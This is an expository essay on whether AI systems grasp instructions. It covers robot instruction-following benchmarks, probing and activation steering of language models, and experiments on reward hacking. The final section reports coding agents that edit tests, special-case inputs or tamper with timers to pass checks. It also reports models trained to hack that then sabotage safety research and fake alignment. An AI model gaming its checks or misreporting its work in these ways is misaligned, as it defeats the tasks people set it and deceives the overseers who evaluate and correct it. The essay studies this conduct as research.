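### Acting on words in physical settings

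With a robot, researchers can see which object it reaches for, but a robot can also succeed while ignoring its instructions. If a table holds one cup and one saucer, and every training example shows the cup going onto the saucer, the robot can do the right thing without any words. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this problem with conditional entropy:

H(T | S) = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

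Here s is a scene, t is a task, and the result is the average number of bits of information that the instruction has to supply once the robot has seen the scene. A scene with one possible task needs 0 bits, and one with 16 equally common tasks needs 4. Guo and colleagues built a benchmark with 75 training tasks in six scene set-ups, four with 16 tasks, one with 7 and one with 4. The average is

(64 × 4 + 7 × 2.81 + 4 × 2) / 75 ≈ 3.78 bits

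An established benchmark, LIBERO, needs only 0.88 bits by the same measure, so a robot can do quite well there mostly by looking.

The researchers trained nine robot models on these tasks in simulation and tested them at four levels. L0 repeats the training conditions. L1 keeps the instruction but swaps the positions of objects, L2 keeps the scene but combines familiar words into a new instruction, and L3 changes both the layout and the instruction. The researchers scored intent, whether the robot went for the right object or followed the right route, separately from execution, whether it physically managed the step. This comes close to separating a failure to understand a command from a failure to carry it out. A fifth of the score depended on the robot doing nothing unrelated after it had finished.

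π0.5, the best model on average, had an intent score of 99.1% on spatial instructions at L0, but only 45.5% when the objects swapped places. The score of an older version, π0, fell from 98.2% to zero. On instructions about colour, size and shape, π0.5 fell from 100% at L0 to 34.2% at L3. In these failures, the robots chose the wrong action rather than carrying out the right one clumsily.

π0.5 was not ignoring language altogether. Without any instruction, its average intent score across the whole benchmark was 12.3%, compared with 55.7% when it had one. It seems to have used the words partly as a label for a movement it had practised, much as someone might learn that a certain sound means "reach towards the far corner". The label worked until the object was somewhere else.

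Guo and colleagues looked for the source of the problem. The part of π0.5 that processes language and images answered only 3 of 20 questions about the objects in a scene. They then built a robot model around Qwen3-VL, which had answered 19 of the 20. The new model's intent scores still fell from 67.9% at L0 to 6.3%, 31.1% and 14.8% at the other levels. Having a component that could describe the scene correctly was not enough to make the robot act correctly on a description of it. Anyone who defines understanding as an ability would have to say which of these two abilities counts, and for a command it is surely the ability to act correctly.

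The collapse may partly reflect how the researchers trained the models. Doubling the number of demonstrations improved all the scores but left the gaps about as large, and using five wordings of each instruction instead of one helped at L1 and L3. They didn't try training with more varied layouts, which might help more. A small trial with a real robot found a similar drop, from 20 successes in 40 attempts on familiar instructions to 6 in 40 on new ones, though the new instructions may also have been harder. The main results include no human scores, but people would presumably find most of these tasks easy, since they involve picking up or stacking a few simple objects.

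In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) kept the scene and the goal fixed and changed only the wording. For one goal, the robot was told to move a mustard bottle so that the bottle was to the right of a raisin box. Another wording was to move the bottle so that the box was to the left of the bottle. Both required the same movement. The researchers tested three robot models on twelve goals, with eight starting positions and three wordings, for a total of 864 simulated runs.

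The robots reached a stable placement 12.2 percentage points more often when the instruction described the position of the object they had to move. For the mustard bottle, they succeeded in 20 of 24 runs with that wording and in 2 of 24 with the other. But when the task was to put a cube behind a bowl, they did better with the wording that was worse on average. People may also find the other wording for the mustard bottle more awkward, though the study didn't measure this. Even if they took a moment longer to understand it, we would still expect them to put the bottle on the correct side.

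The runs also exposed a weakness in the scoring. In one, the robot was told to put the cube behind the bowl but moved the bowl instead. The cube was then behind the bowl, so the run counted as a success. On Searle's analysis, the content of a command is that the hearer does a certain action, and this robot produced the arrangement described without doing the action commanded. The robots reached the requested placement at some point in 43.2% of runs, but it was still in place at the end of only 21.8%. Both figures include three goals that were already satisfied before the robot moved.

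Abbas and colleagues then gave the language components of the three models the simpler task of saying what arrangement each instruction asked for. With text alone, the component from FLUX 3 Action got all ten instructions right in the easier wording and four out of ten in the harder one. In all six errors it reversed the relation, for example by taking the mustard instruction to mean that the bottle should go on the left. The component from Cosmos3 Nano got all twenty right with text alone, but made mistakes on two of the harder instructions when it also received pictures of the scene. These misreadings could explain some of the robots' failures, but Abbas and colleagues don't claim that they do, because testing a component's answers can't show how the robot uses the same information when it moves.

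## What is represented inside a model when it reads an instruction

A robot's language component can correctly describe the requested arrangement while the robot produces a different one. To find out what happens in between, researchers have to examine the network. They can record every number it computes while processing an instruction, and change those numbers to see the effect.

### Probes and steering

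The vectors that a language model computes for each token, layer by layer, typically contain thousands of numbers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether these vectors carry the information that a sender wants criticism. She writes messages from people who want it and people who don't, runs the model on each, and saves the vector h from one layer at the last position before the reply. Then she fits a probe, usually by choosing weights w and a constant c so that

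w · h + c

is positive for one kind of message and negative for the other. Finally, she tries the probe on messages she didn't use to fit it. She needs this last step because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a hundred messages perfectly even if she labels them at random.

To steer the model, she adds another vector, v, while it is replying:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. She might set v to the probe's weights, or to the difference between the average vectors for the two kinds of message. The later layers then compute with h′ instead of h.

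An invented network shows why a probe can find information that has no effect on behaviour. Let b be one of the numbers in h, equal to 1 when the sender wants recognition and −1 when she wants criticism. Suppose the later layers produce criticism whenever the score

s = 2 − kb

is above zero. A probe that reads b is always right, whatever k is. If k is 0, b has no influence on the reply. If k is 0.5, the scores are 1.5 and 2.5, so b does have an influence, but everyone gets criticism anyway. Steering b up to 5 brings the score down to −0.5, and the criticism stops. Successful steering therefore rules out k = 0. It doesn't show that b decides anything at its normal values, since no ordinary message sets b to 5.

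### Recognition or criticism

Someone who shows a model a birdhouse she has built may want congratulations or a list of faults. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether a model's internal activity distinguishes these two wishes. The messages aren't all commands, but the model, like the manager's assistant, must work out what the sender wants from it.

Kwon wrote a pair of messages for each of 60 objects. Both ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one, the sender began by saying that she was proud of the object and didn't usually share what she made. In the other, she began by asking for bluntness. Kwon phrased each opening eight ways. The probe used only the vector at the end of the message, where the nearest words were the same in both versions, so it couldn't succeed just by recognizing those words.

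Kwon fitted the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, it was right 74% of the time at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. A classifier that only counted words scored 48% on the unseen phrasings, about the same as guessing. Probes reached 100% on all six models in the main comparison. They also reached 99% on versions of two models that had only been pretrained, so this information doesn't depend on training to follow instructions.

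In a harder version, the sender didn't state her wish. She said the object was a birthday present for her mother, which suggests she wanted recognition, or that it was going in her portfolio, which suggests she wanted criticism. Probes identified the implied wish 87% to 95% of the time across the six models, compared with 65% for a method that only counted words.

The replies matched the wishes less well. When the sender wanted recognition, 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies gave only that, and the rest offered unrequested feedback. Kwon then steered the model along the probe's weights at layer 30, and the figure rose to 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. At 1.5 times that, the replies became incoherent. Kwon scored the replies automatically with a word list, but three people who judged 60 replies without knowing which were steered found a similar rise, from 71% to 100%.

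The problem appeared clearly in three of the six models:

| Model | Wish for recognition respected | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted worked about as well as steering, at 93%. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure to 45%. Kwon suggests the model treated the vaguer instruction as permission to help.

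Kwon describes the intent as "discarded", which seems too strong. The three models with the problem gave feedback to 35% to 43% of senders who wanted recognition, but to 68% to 80% of those who asked for criticism. Their replies therefore depended on the wish, but too weakly, as when k in the invented network is above zero but too small.

### What the steering changed

Steering might work because a large enough push in any direction disrupts the usual reply. To check this, Kwon steered two models towards each wish in turn on 24 messages and counted how many more replies contained feedback when steering towards criticism. The difference was 14 on Qwen2.5-3B and 16 on Qwen2.5-7B. None of 48 random directions of the same strength did as well, but the best reached 13 and 15. The chosen direction probably does differ from a random one, but by less than a rise from 65% to 98% suggests.

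Steering towards recognition might also just suppress feedback. When Kwon applied it to senders who had explicitly asked for criticism, the share who got any fell from 77% to 7% on one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% on the other, and from 68% to 42% on Llama. Kwon may be right that the added wish for recognition overrode the stated request, but a direction that turned feedback off would produce the same result.

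Kwon prefers the first explanation mainly because the steering direction had a cosine of only 0.09 to 0.13 with a direction that separated replies containing feedback from those without it. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are at right angles. But a low cosine is weak evidence that two directions track different things. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used three methods to find a direction for the *same* outcome, and the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.02 to 0.30 with one another.

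Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied what happens when a developer's instruction conflicts with a user's, for example when one asks for a structured data format and the other for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only 10% of these conflicts. A probe of the model's internal activity predicted which instruction it would follow 97% of the time, but a classifier given only the type of conflict and how the instructions were presented reached 80%. In a smaller set of four conflicts, steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised genuine compliance with the developer only from 13% to 16%, while steering with the average of four separate probes raised it to 53%. The most accurate probe therefore may not identify what controls the reply.

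Kwon's study has other limits. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, its main results come from open models that are small by current standards, and most of its evidence concerns a single contrast. On a different contrast, between wanting support and wanting practical help, probes identified the implied wish 71% to 86% of the time, but steering did no better than random directions on the two models reported. Kwon also chose each model's steering layer by trying many. For two models, Kwon used half of the objects to choose the layer and the other half to confirm the effect. For the other four, Kwon used the same messages to choose the layer and measure the effect, which may have made steering look more effective than it was.

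### Whether a probe finds intent or something that goes with it

A sceptic can accept all of Kwon's figures and still say that the probe found only something that tends to accompany intent. Differences inside a network are easy to produce. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that adding a single sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning gives the same question a distinguishable internal representation. It therefore matters which difference a probe has detected.

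Kwon tested whether the probe might have detected explicit requests or warmth instead of what the sender wanted. Only the senders who wanted criticism had made an explicit request. When both kinds of sender made one, probes on four models still scored 90% to 100%, compared with 69% for counting words. Warmth was a possible explanation because a present for one's mother is a warmer subject than a portfolio. To test this, Kwon trained probes only on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. They scored 83% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% on Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would give 50%, so much of what the probe had learned on Llama depended on the warm setting.

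Counting words is also an easy baseline to beat. Training a word counter on "blunt" doesn't help it classify "harsh", while any decent language model represents the two words as similar. A probe could therefore do well on new phrasings because the network groups words with related meanings, without any inference about the sender. A classifier that uses word similarity would be a stronger baseline.

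The sceptic may go further and agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that any implicit beliefs a language model has are about which tokens tend to go together. On this view, the network has learned that some openings usually come before congratulations and others before criticism. The 99% accuracy on models trained only to predict text fits this view well. But people congratulate or criticize partly because of what the sender wants, so a network that predicts their replies across many wordings may need a state that tracks the sender's wish.

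We could learn more from cases where a person's wish differs from what the usual signs suggest. For example, someone whose portfolio piece has just been rejected may want comfort rather than criticism, and someone who has made a present for her mother may want to know about any faults before she wraps it. Similarly, an internal state that marks the manager's Friday appointment as medical would usually occur alongside one that marks it as something she wants to keep. A researcher could separate the two by adding to the prompt that she has been hoping for an excuse to cancel.

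### Instructions as directions

It is easier to establish what an explicit instruction asks for. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, took requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" and made a second version of each with an added instruction, for example to use the data format JSON. They then averaged the differences between the two versions' vectors:

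v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ)

Here hᵢ comes from request i alone and hᵢ⁺ from the same request with the instruction. Anything about Messi is in both, so it largely cancels and leaves what the instruction added. The researchers then used v to steer models on new requests that didn't contain the instruction. Compliance with format instructions rose to about 30%, from about 10% by accident. The researchers built another vector from requests for brevity, and as they increased its strength, a film plot shrank from 324 words to 23.

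These vectors carry only part of what the written instructions contribute, since the same models complied 60% to 90% of the time when given the instructions in words. Averaging also loses any detail that varies between examples. A vector for "end with this exact sentence" worked poorly because the sentence was different in each example.

When Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from instructions *not* to use a particular word, adding it made that word more likely. This one direction did not capture the whole instruction, apparently because averaging kept the word but lost the "not". They got the intended effect by building a vector for including the word and subtracting it. The result doesn't show that the models misunderstood the prohibition, because a model has to represent a forbidden word in some way to avoid it.

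Steering can also make replies worse. Stolfo and colleagues saw small drops in quality and occasional nonsense, and *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes this loss of quality as a common problem when steering emphasizes an instruction too strongly.

### Robots that register the target and take something else

Robots provide clearer evidence of a gap between representing an instruction and acting on it, because the requested item is a visible object. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed robots in familiar scenes but told them to pick up an object other than the one usually paired with each scene. In simulation, four robot models went for the usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the models also controlled real robots, which picked up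 the requested object in 5.8% and 3.3% of trials.

The words still had some influence. In one set of tasks, where the same scene is paired with several goals, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut success from 97% or more to between 4% and 12%. Probes could also accurately identify which object the new instruction had named. But the probe results might show only that the network retained information about the noun, not that it connected the word with a particular object on the table.

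Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for that connection in *Beyond Linear Decodability*. They studied robot models built on video generators. These models predict both how a scene will change and how the robot should move. The researchers used probes to tell, from a model's activity for one small region of the image, whether that region belonged to the requested object or to another candidate. In a model that mostly ignored instructions, the probes averaged 51.5%, where guessing would give 50%. After the researchers trained the model on scenes that paired the same starting view with different instructions, the probes' average rose to 77.5% and the robot's success rate on new scenes rose from 11% to 48%.

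Ji and colleagues proposed that two signals compete to control the robot, one from the instruction and one from habit. To isolate the instruction's signal for two objects A and B, they subtracted the activity for B from the activity for A, once when the instruction named A and once when it named B. If we call these differences d_A and d_B, then

I = (d_A − d_B) / 2

The objects' appearance and the robot's habit contribute equally to both differences, so they cancel and leave only the instruction's signal, I. Strengthening I at the requested object raised success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0% without retraining. Moving the signal associated with habit onto the requested object worked about as well, with 50.8% success.

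These robots therefore had a weak trace of the instruction, already in a form that the rest of the network could act on, but habit outweighed it. Ji and colleagues show this for only one family of designs, and we can't assume that language models fail for the same reason. But it fits Kwon's results, where some models seem to have had a habit of offering feedback that the sender's wish only partly overcame.

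### Concepts held in mind on request

Larger models allow a different kind of test, in which the instruction is about the model's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each single-token word in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how much a small change to a vector would raise the chance of producing that word now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. When applied to a vector, it ranks the words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce.

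The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared in later layers. None of this showed in the copied text. When they told the model to *ignore* a concept, the concept appeared much less often than when they told it to think about the concept, but more often than when they didn't mention it.

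Gurnee and colleagues also tested how changing these concepts affected the model's answers. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, but only the author question depended on it. A probe for the passage's language could succeed in both tasks without revealing this difference.

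Whether a model uses a piece of information depends partly on what the instruction asks it to do with that information. The researchers acknowledge that the lens gives an incomplete picture. It misses concepts that need more than one token, and the activity it describes accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the vectors.

### How far this amounts to understanding

On a model-based account, a system understands something if it has the right internal structure. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose three tiers of such understanding. Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and tracks changes. Principled understanding replaces memorized facts with a procedure that unifies them, much as EQUATION does for the entries in LOOK-UP.

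Their main example of the first tier is a feature, or direction in a network's activity, for the Golden Gate Bridge. Other researchers found it in Claude 3 Sonnet and showed that it responded to the bridge in different languages and in pictures, that its strongest responses were all to that bridge, and that strengthening it made the model bring the bridge into unrelated answers. These are good tests for a representation of intent too. Kwon's evidence is fairly good on the first test, since the probe worked across wordings. It is weaker on the second, because warmth and related words could also explain the results, and mixed on the third, because steering also suppressed criticism that people had asked for.

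For the Friday command, the first tier would let an agent recognize "physio at 3" and "Dr Patel" as medical appointments. The second would let it keep track of which meetings it has already moved. The third would require something like a general procedure for deciding which arrangements a person would give up for a given purpose. The evidence on instructions mostly concerns the first tier, although the Claude experiments on intermediate steps in arithmetic go somewhat beyond it. Beckmann and Queloz warn that a network can use several different mechanisms side by side for the same task, which makes its understanding quite unlike ours. So even if researchers found a sensible mechanism behind the agent's answer one Friday, a different mechanism might produce its answer the next.

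The experiments support the model-based account. They are hard to reconcile with the view that networks hold only surface patterns of words, and they show that a network can act wrongly even when it carries the relevant information. They provide no evidence that a model experiences anything when it reads a command. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question, but they found that suppressing the concepts shown by the lens made Sonnet 4.5 describe its own "stream of consciousness" in flatter, more mechanical language. Suppression had the same effect on the model's descriptions of other people's feelings, such as those of someone waiting by the phone for bad news, so the result concerns how the model writes about experience.

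## Experiments in which the reward and the instruction disagree

In Ji and colleagues' robots, habit outweighed the instruction. Language models may learn similar habits, because developers train them using automatic checks that a model can sometimes pass without doing the task. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in a way that the person who set the task ruled out or plainly didn't want. They study it by giving a model a task in which it can score well only by disobeying its instructions.

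### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such tasks from two established sets of programming problems. LiveCodeBench contains short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench contains faults from real software projects with many files. Each problem has a written description and a set of tests for the finished code. The researchers used a language model to alter the tests so that no correct program could pass. In one problem, the program has to count the whole numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. The right count for one range is 2, but a program passes the altered test only if it returns 3.

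The researchers made two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes the answer that a single test expects. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that expects a different answer to the same input, so the tests contradict each other as well as the description. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the known correct solution could pass, which helped leave 349 sound tasks in each version.

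The agents could read and edit the tests, and after a failed submission they saw what had gone wrong and could try again. They were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Passing therefore meant breaking the instructions, so Zhong and colleagues call an agent's pass rate its cheating rate.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the answer needed to pass, or that returned different outputs for the same input. Agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the cheating.

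In the one-off tasks, an agent that followed the test instead of the description may have guessed that the description was out of date and that the user wanted what the test required. A programmer might reasonably make the same guess. That explanation doesn't work for the conflicting tasks, because nobody wants a function that must return both 4 and 5 for the same input. GPT-5's lower pass rate on the conflicting tasks may mean that some of its one-off passes were guesses of this kind, or only that contradictory tests are harder to pass.

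Zhong and colleagues also tried four wordings of the instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four forbade changing the tests. The loosest asked the agent to implement the function as described and pass all the tests, and the next omitted the request to pass them. With either wording, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest told the agent to examine the tests critically, stop if one was flawed, and not shape the code to fit it. This cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's to 33%.

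The loosest wording contains two requirements that can't both be met, so an agent that passes the tests has obeyed only half of the instruction. The second wording doesn't mention passing, but the agents pursued it anyway, probably because passing had earned rewards in their training. GPT-5's 1% cheating rate shows that it could recognize the contradiction and act on it when the instructions told it to look. But explicit wording helped much less in large projects. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with a similarly strict instruction, compared with 66% under a looser one.

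The experimental set-up may partly explain that. The researchers told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but also returned their failed submissions and required them to carry on. When the researchers gave agents a phrase that would end the run and call for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. For the two OpenAI models, most of the cheating depended on having no accepted way to follow the instruction.

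### Cheating on ordinary evaluations

Models also cheat on tasks they could complete honestly. In June 2025 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, models such as o3 cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways, for example by interfering with the clock that timed their programs. When METR later asked a model about its behavior, the model answered that this behavior was not what users wanted.

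A year later, cheating made it hard for METR to measure a model at all. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate depended on how it counted those attempts:

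| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest because it counts anything that passed the check as a success, while the lowest counts only cases where the model did the task it was given. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of what the model can do.

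METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. Using a disallowed strategy violates the literal instruction, while exploiting a fault may violate only its intent, because the instruction's writer can't rule out a fault they don't know about. METR also thinks that a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, which fits the results from ImpossibleBench. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

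### Rewarding the shortcut in training

These evaluations test finished models, so they don't show how the models came to favour the score over the instruction. Other researchers have produced the behaviour in training. *Countdown-Code* reports that models can learn reward hacking from worked examples even if only 1% of them contain it. Later training with rewards brings the behaviour back and spreads it to other kinds of task.

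Training can teach a model to use loopholes that its instructions explicitly forbid. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on programming problems with known loopholes. The instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, but the models were rewarded for passing the tests by any method. All four learned to use the loopholes under most of the training settings.

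Golechha and colleagues were trying to reproduce a study that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had published in November 2025. The Anthropic researchers let a model learn to hack in coding environments from the company's own training. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the model then sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims, none of which had anything to do with passing tests. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

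The Anthropic researchers also told the model in its training instructions that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the broader misconduct didn't follow.

Jose and Stastny found the same thing with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They trained it on 103 problems whose tests were wrong, following the design of ImpossibleBench, and gave it hints about the loopholes. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so nearly every time. They then tested the models in invented situations, such as a trading firm where an AI assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for a violation. Models that had learned to hack without being given permission became clearly more misaligned, while those trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

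The results of Golechha and colleagues are less clear. Their models consistently learned to hack, but the resulting misalignment varied widely between models and tests. They also trained one model under six instructions, and on two of their tests the most misaligned versions were ones whose instructions encouraged hacking. They ran each version only once, with a training setting they later suspected of reducing misalignment, so this is weak evidence against the Anthropic result. Still, it suggests that the effect of permission depends on the model or the details of training.

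### How permission changes what a reward teaches

Adding permission in this way is called inoculation prompting. During training, the instruction allows or even requests the unwanted behaviour, and developers remove that part before anyone uses the model. Encouraging the behaviour can limit the damage because changing the instruction changes what the model learns from the reward.

Suppose a developer trains an agent on practice calendars, using an automatic test that checks only whether Friday afternoon is empty. The developer instructs the agent to clear the afternoon but keep anything medical. The agent deletes everything and earns the reward, so training makes it more likely to delete everything when given that instruction. Training could do this by strengthening a general tendency to ignore any part of an instruction that the agent would lose reward by following. Now suppose the developer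 adds that this is a dummy calendar and the agent may delete whatever it likes. The agent does the same thing and gets the same reward, but it hasn't disobeyed, so the reward doesn't strengthen disobedience.

Permission can also make the lesson weaker. Here is a simple model with invented numbers, in which developers train the agent on examples of deleting everything. Let the log-odds of total deletion, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the agent does it divided by the probability that it doesn't, be

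g + p

where g is a general tendency that applies under every instruction, and p is 5 if the instruction gives permission and 0 if it doesn't. If g starts at −3, the agent deletes everything about 5% of the time without permission and 88% of the time with it.

Each training example pushes g upwards by an amount proportional to 1 minus the probability of deletion. This difference is 0.95 without permission and 0.12 with it, so the push is about eight times as strong without permission. If training continues until the agent deletes everything 95% of the time, g rises to about 2.9 without permission but only to about −2.1 with it, because p supplies the rest. If both agents then receive an ordinary request that doesn't permit deletion, the agent trained without permission deletes everything 95% of the time, and the agent trained with permission does so 11% of the time.

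Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose roughly this explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*. If an instruction already makes a behaviour more likely, training on examples of that behaviour changes the model less in general. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals.

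Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, applied the method to reward hacking. They trained a small model on programs written to pass the visible test and fail otherwise, with instructions that asked for such programs. Given ordinary instructions afterwards, it hacked less and wrote correct programs more often than a model trained without the request. In the Anthropic study, by contrast, the model still hacked, and inoculation prevented only the wider misconduct.

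Both groups tested whether any change of wording would have the same effect. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one about which programming language to avoid, worked much worse. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with an instruction that resembled a successful one but didn't mention the code's faults, and it failed to prevent emergent misalignment. So the meaning of the permission matters to some extent, but small changes in wording can matter too. In a test about agreeing with users' mistakes, Wichers and colleagues told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

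Surprise probably explains only part of the effect. In four comparisons, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, as the theory predicts, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth comparison, the instructions worked even though none of them drew out any hacking before training. They may have made hacking more probable without making it common enough to observe, but the theory can't explain this case without some such assumption.

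Jose and Stastny provide a stronger reason for doubt. Before training Llama to hack, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The resulting models spoke well of hacking, even when challenged, and learned to hack faster. If making hacking less surprising were enough to prevent misalignment, the documents should have helped. Instead, these models became more misaligned than models that learned to hack without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an association between hacking and misconduct from earlier training. Permitting hacking in the instruction still reduced misalignment in these models, though one wording worked unreliably.

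Tan and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits this better. A model trained on bad behaviour may become broadly misaligned because the examples seem to come from someone with bad intentions, and an inoculating instruction may prevent this by giving another reason for the behaviour. A favourable opinion of hacking in general might not provide such a reason for a particular hack that nobody has permitted. This is still a hypothesis, and their experiments trained models on examples, not with rewards.

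Inoculation doesn't necessarily remove the misconduct, either. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on ordinary questions but could misbehave when an instruction resembled the one used in training, even if it meant the opposite. Tan and colleagues had similarly found that "You write secure code" brought out misconduct in a model inoculated against insecure code. In the calendar example, training could raise p as well as g, and the agent might then respond to anything that looked like the permission. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training on the model's own answers reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

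These results make it hard to say the models simply understood the permission. The instruction's meaning affected what they learned, but its form partly determined when the misconduct returned. A person who had permission to cheat in a practice exam wouldn't start cheating because a later exam paper had "You must not cheat" printed in a similar typeface.

### Whether the models knew what was wanted

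When a model follows the score instead of the instruction, it may have misunderstood what the person wanted, which is quite plausible for the loosely worded tasks. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the task was to stop a program from using outdated setting names, but an altered test still expected an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 passed the test by keeping that priority, which it justified as support for older versions. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misread the task.

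Some programs passed two contradictory tests by giving different answers to the same input. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for this, because nothing in the description called for this behavior and an agent could hardly write such a program without using the fact that the tests disagreed. The strict instructions also specified what to do about flawed tests, so the agent didn't have to infer it.

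A second possibility is that the model understood the instruction but something else determined what it did. The training experiments support this. In the six-way comparison by Golechha and colleagues, the model learned to hack soonest when told to hack and latest when told not to, although with one run for each instruction the order could be partly luck. The prohibition seems to have had some effect, but the reward overcame it. It would also be strange if training on programming problems had made the model unable to understand "don't".

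METR's 2025 report supports this second reading less than it seems to. The model answered that its conduct wasn't what users wanted, but it did so afterwards, with a record of its actions in its context. Someone who had never seen the task could reach the same verdict from that record. The answer shows that the model can judge such conduct, but not that it made that judgment when it chose the shortcut. It may just be the answer that usually follows a question like that.

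What a model writes can also be an unreliable guide to what training has done to it. Golechha and colleagues found cases in which a model reasoned through an honest solution and then submitted a hack. This happened more often in runs with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, although the researchers compared only a few runs. Jose and Stastny's models wrote approvingly of hacking but still became more misaligned after learning to do it.

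Developers can train models to report their own violations more accurately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that writes a separate report after its answer and is rewarded if the report is honest, even when the model admits breaking instructions. Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions without admitting it only 4.4% of the time on average. The share of violations it hid depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it did so in 20% of runs, for example, it would have hidden more than a fifth of its violations. An honest report also doesn't necessarily show that the model recognized the violation as it happened, because a model could learn to report honestly by checking its finished work against the instructions.

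To separate these explanations, researchers would have to look inside the model just before it takes the shortcut. They could train a probe on other tasks to detect whether the user would object to an action. If the probe worked on honest runs but found nothing at that moment, that would be evidence that the model had misunderstood the instruction. If the probe did detect that the user would object, and strengthening that signal made the model stop and report the flawed test, the model had probably understood the instruction but not acted on it. Ji and colleagues got a similar result with robots when they strengthened a weak signal from the instruction.

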